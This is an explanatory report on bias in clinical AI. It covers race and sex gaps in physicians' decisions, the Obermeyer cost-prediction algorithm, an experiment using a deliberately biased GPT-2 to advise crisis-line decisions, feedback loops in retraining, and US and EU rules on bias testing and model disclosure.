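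These figures don't show what the right prescribing rate is. Doctors may have given white patients too many opioids as well as giving Black patients too few. Either way, a classifier trained to predict who received an opioid would learn the difference.

In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) showed 720 physicians recorded interviews with actors playing patients with chest pain. The physicians recommended catheterization for 90.6% of men and 84.7% of women. The rates for white and Black patients were also 90.6% and 84.7%. Schulman and colleagues reported each difference as an odds ratio of 0.6, which many readers took to mean that women and Black patients were 40% less likely to be referred. They were actually about 7% less likely. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is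 common.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch made that point in a reply the same year, *Misunderstandings about the Effects of Race and Sex on Physicians' Referrals for Cardiac Catheterization*. They also noted that physicians referred white men, Black men and white women at the same rate, 90.6%, but Black women at 78.8%. The lower rate for Black women therefore accounted for both the sex gap and the race gap. An audit of a classifier trained on such decisions could find a gap by sex and another by race without showing that all the affected patients were Black women.

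Other treatments show similar patterns. In their paper on race signals in nursing notes, Adam and colleagues cite research showing that physicians were less likely to give Black patients clot-dissolving drugs for acute coronary syndromes, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks.

### From a score to an alert

Suppose a hospital wants software to find patients with chest pain who may need catheterization. An existing inequality could pass through it in five steps:

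1. Bio-ClinicalBERT turns a woman's notes into an embedding.
2. A classifier, trained on which past patients doctors sent for catheterization, turns the embedding into a score of 0.28.
3. The alert program compares the score with a threshold of 0.30 and sends nothing.
4. Her doctor receives no alert and doesn't refer her.
5. Her record now describes a patient with chest pain and no catheterization, and the hospital later uses it to train a new classifier.

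Evidence for the first two steps comes from research on stored records. Classifiers built on clinical BERT models perform better for some demographic groups than for others, but many of these gaps are unstable, and the associations in an embedding predict them poorly.

A small bias changes alerts only for patients whose scores are near the threshold. If a classifier triggers an alert at 0.30 and scores every woman 0.03 too low, it misses alerts only for women whose correct scores fall between 0.30 and 0.33. There might be 5 such women in every 1,000, or 50. Zhang and colleagues counted significant gaps on test records, so we can't tell from their count how many alerts a working hospital would gain or lose. Finding out would require the hospital's own threshold and the distribution of scores among its patients.

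A missing alert is also harder to correct than a false one. A doctor can examine the patient and dismiss a false alarm, but without an alert, the doctor has no particular reason to look again.

### A deployed algorithm that predicted costs

The best-documented case of racial bias in a working health care algorithm involved a commercial program that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as additional nursing support. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The program was not a language model. It used insurance data rather than the text of notes, and race was not an input.

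The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great medical need. Cost was a poor substitute for need because health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore give a Black patient a lower score than a white patient with as many illnesses.

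Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of automatically considered patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

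The hospital also asked doctors to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile. This gave doctors a chance to correct the scores, but they made up only a small part of the difference. The case therefore provides evidence about both the score and doctors' response to it. It shows unequal access to extra care, but Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how much the patients' health suffered as a result.

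Changing what the program predicted worked much better. When the researchers trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Seven years later, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode with Obermeyer, revisited the case and covered how much progress the industry had made.

The same mistake is easy to make with text. Zhang and colleagues used billing codes as labels, and some diagnoses were missing from those codes. Removing every trace of race from the notes would not have restored the missing diagnoses.

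### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) directly tested how people act on a biased language model's advice. The participants were 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, all about men having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might become violent.

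A program randomly described each man as African-American or Caucasian, and either described him as Muslim or didn't mention his religion. Different participants could therefore get the same emergency with the man described differently, as in a counterfactual test, but with people making the decisions.

One group of participants received no advice. The others received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2. Using only 2,000 short example sentences, the researchers had fine-tuned one version to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

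Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help." Others saw only a flag when the model's advice indicated a risk of violence, and no flag when it favored medical help.

The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call them for African-American men than for Caucasian men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

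| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, African-American men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

\* Significant at p ≤ 0.05.

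Neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias without advice, but both did when given biased instructions, so clinical experience offered no clear protection. If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

The biased flags produced no significant difference by race or religion. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. For race, the evidence from clinicians is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The odds ratios for African-American men were 1.54 with biased instructions and 1.12 with biased flags, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.25, calculated from the published confidence intervals). The evidence is stronger for Muslim men (p ≈ 0.03 for the same comparison).

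Another result is stronger evidence that wording has an effect. When the biased model favored calling the police, an instruction made the odds that clinicians would call them 2.82 times as high. A flag from the same model had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87). The difference between the two effects is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Clinicians also responded less to the unbiased model when it used flags instead of instructions (odds ratios of 1.57 and 2.74, respectively), and non-experts showed no significant response to its flags. A hospital that uses flags may therefore limit the harm from a biased model but lose some of the benefit of an unbiased one.

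The participants worked online, without a real emergency or patient. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have made people more careful than a name or voice would have, so Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bias in the group without advice. Because the researchers made the model biased on purpose, the experiment measures how people respond to biased advice, not how biased advice from Bio-ClinicalBERT or BioGPT would be.

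*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites a study in which incorrect recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants than they were without advice.

Doctors and other reviewers sometimes overrule software on a large scale. Medicare has been testing AI for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and review by clinical staff raised the figure to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the software had not. But an overall figure doesn't show whether they corrected its mistakes equally often for every group of patients. These reviewers were also assigned to check the requests, but when a model fails to raise an alert, nobody is required to review the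 case.

### When decisions become training data

A doctor's decisions go into the patient's record. If software misses a woman's heart disease and nobody tests her, her record will lack the diagnosis, and an audit of the records can't detect such omissions.

Many people assume that such a loop must make inequality worse each time a hospital retrains its model. Simple arithmetic suggests that it depends on the model. Let g be the gap in treatment between two equally sick groups, r the ratio of the gap in the model's recommendations to the gap in its training data, and f the share of decisions in which doctors follow the model. If they otherwise treat patients as before,

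next gap = f × r × g + (1 − f) × g

Suppose the gap between two patient groups in doctors' decisions is 10 percentage points, and doctors follow the model half the time. Let r be the model's gap divided by the gap in its training data. If r is 0.3, roughly the ratio in the simulation of treatment decisions based on nursing notes, the gap falls to 6.5 points. If r is 1.2, the gap grows to 11 points, and to 12.1 after another round of training and use. The loop widens the gap only if the model amplifies the gap in its training data. A model that reproduces that gap exactly leaves it unchanged, which could still be harmful if doctors would otherwise have narrowed it.

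The formula leaves out changes in the doctors themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which volunteers who had worked with a biased system on a simulated diagnosis task kept making its errors after they stopped receiving its advice. The volunteers were not practicing doctors, but if doctors behave similarly, switching off a biased model would not immediately remove its influence from new records.

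A hospital could measure f by recording each recommendation, the doctor's decision and the patient's group. Nonalgorithmic recommends keeping a record of the alerts that staff override and the outputs they reverse. Measuring r also requires knowing who needed the treatment, which is difficult if the only evidence of need is a doctor's past decision.

### Whether Bio-ClinicalBERT or BioGPT has harmed anyone

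In the main bias experiments on Bio-ClinicalBERT and BioGPT, Kim and colleagues, Soetan, Gray and Wu, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested what the models associate, while Amir and colleagues measured the errors of classifiers on old hospital records. None of them followed patients whose care a tool had influenced, so their results can't show whether any patient was harmed.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Xie and colleagues (2024; not the group that tested projection) used a clinical BERT model to extract seizure outcomes from epilepsy patients' records. The model showed little bias, but outcomes were worse for patients with public insurance and for patients from poorer areas. Those differences may reflect unequal health or unequal care. They are not evidence that the model caused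 either.

To trace harm, researchers would need to know which hospitals use a tool built on one of these models, which patients it flagged, what their doctors did and how the patients fared. A hospital that buys software might not even know which model it contains unless the vendor discloses it.

### What US rules require

As of December 5, 2026, US law forbids discrimination through clinical software but sets no standard test for bias. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools," which include AI, clinical algorithms and predictive analytics, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Organizations that use these tools must also take steps to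 identify and reduce discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

Section 92.210 of the rule, as numbered by GovInfo, requires reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race or sex, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This wording fits a formula that takes race as an input, such as the old kidney equation. It is less clear how it applies to Bio-ClinicalBERT, which has no separate input for race but may use the words "Black male" in a note or proxies for race. The general ban on discrimination applies either way, but a hospital might not look for a problem in a tool that appears not to use race.

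In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the decision covers only provisions that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among them, and the rest of the rule remains in force.

A separate requirement to disclose information about predictive tools is about to end. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool the software offers and give users 31 facts about it, including its training data, known risks and performance. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists demographic validation among the subjects covered. Hospitals can look for unequal performance across groups in this "model card", although the requirement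 does not make equal performance mandatory.

The federal health technology office, ONC, removed both duties in its 2026 rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, known as HTI-5. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still drops the model card. The change takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, so the old duties apply for another three weeks.

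ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also said that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), which opposed the change, compared the cards to nutrition labels. According to Nonalgorithmic, some other opponents replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. This reply is persuasive because a doctor treating one patient can do little with a table of recall by race, while a purchasing committee can refuse to buy the tool.

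The FDA reviews only some of these tools, because many decision support programs fall outside its rules for medical devices. Even among the AI decision support tools the FDA has approved, a survey cited by Omar and colleagues found none that included an evaluation of fairness across patient groups. After December 28, a hospital that wants the information on a model card will have to request it in its contract with the vendor.

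### What EU rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to find and correct bias. Without data on ethnicity, a developer could not calculate a recall gap between ethnic groups.

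These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Under the Act's original timetable, they start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not specify which measure of bias a developer should use or how large a gap is acceptable. A developer could examine its data carefully, report similar accuracy for men and women, and still have a classifier that misses a larger share of sick women than of sick men.
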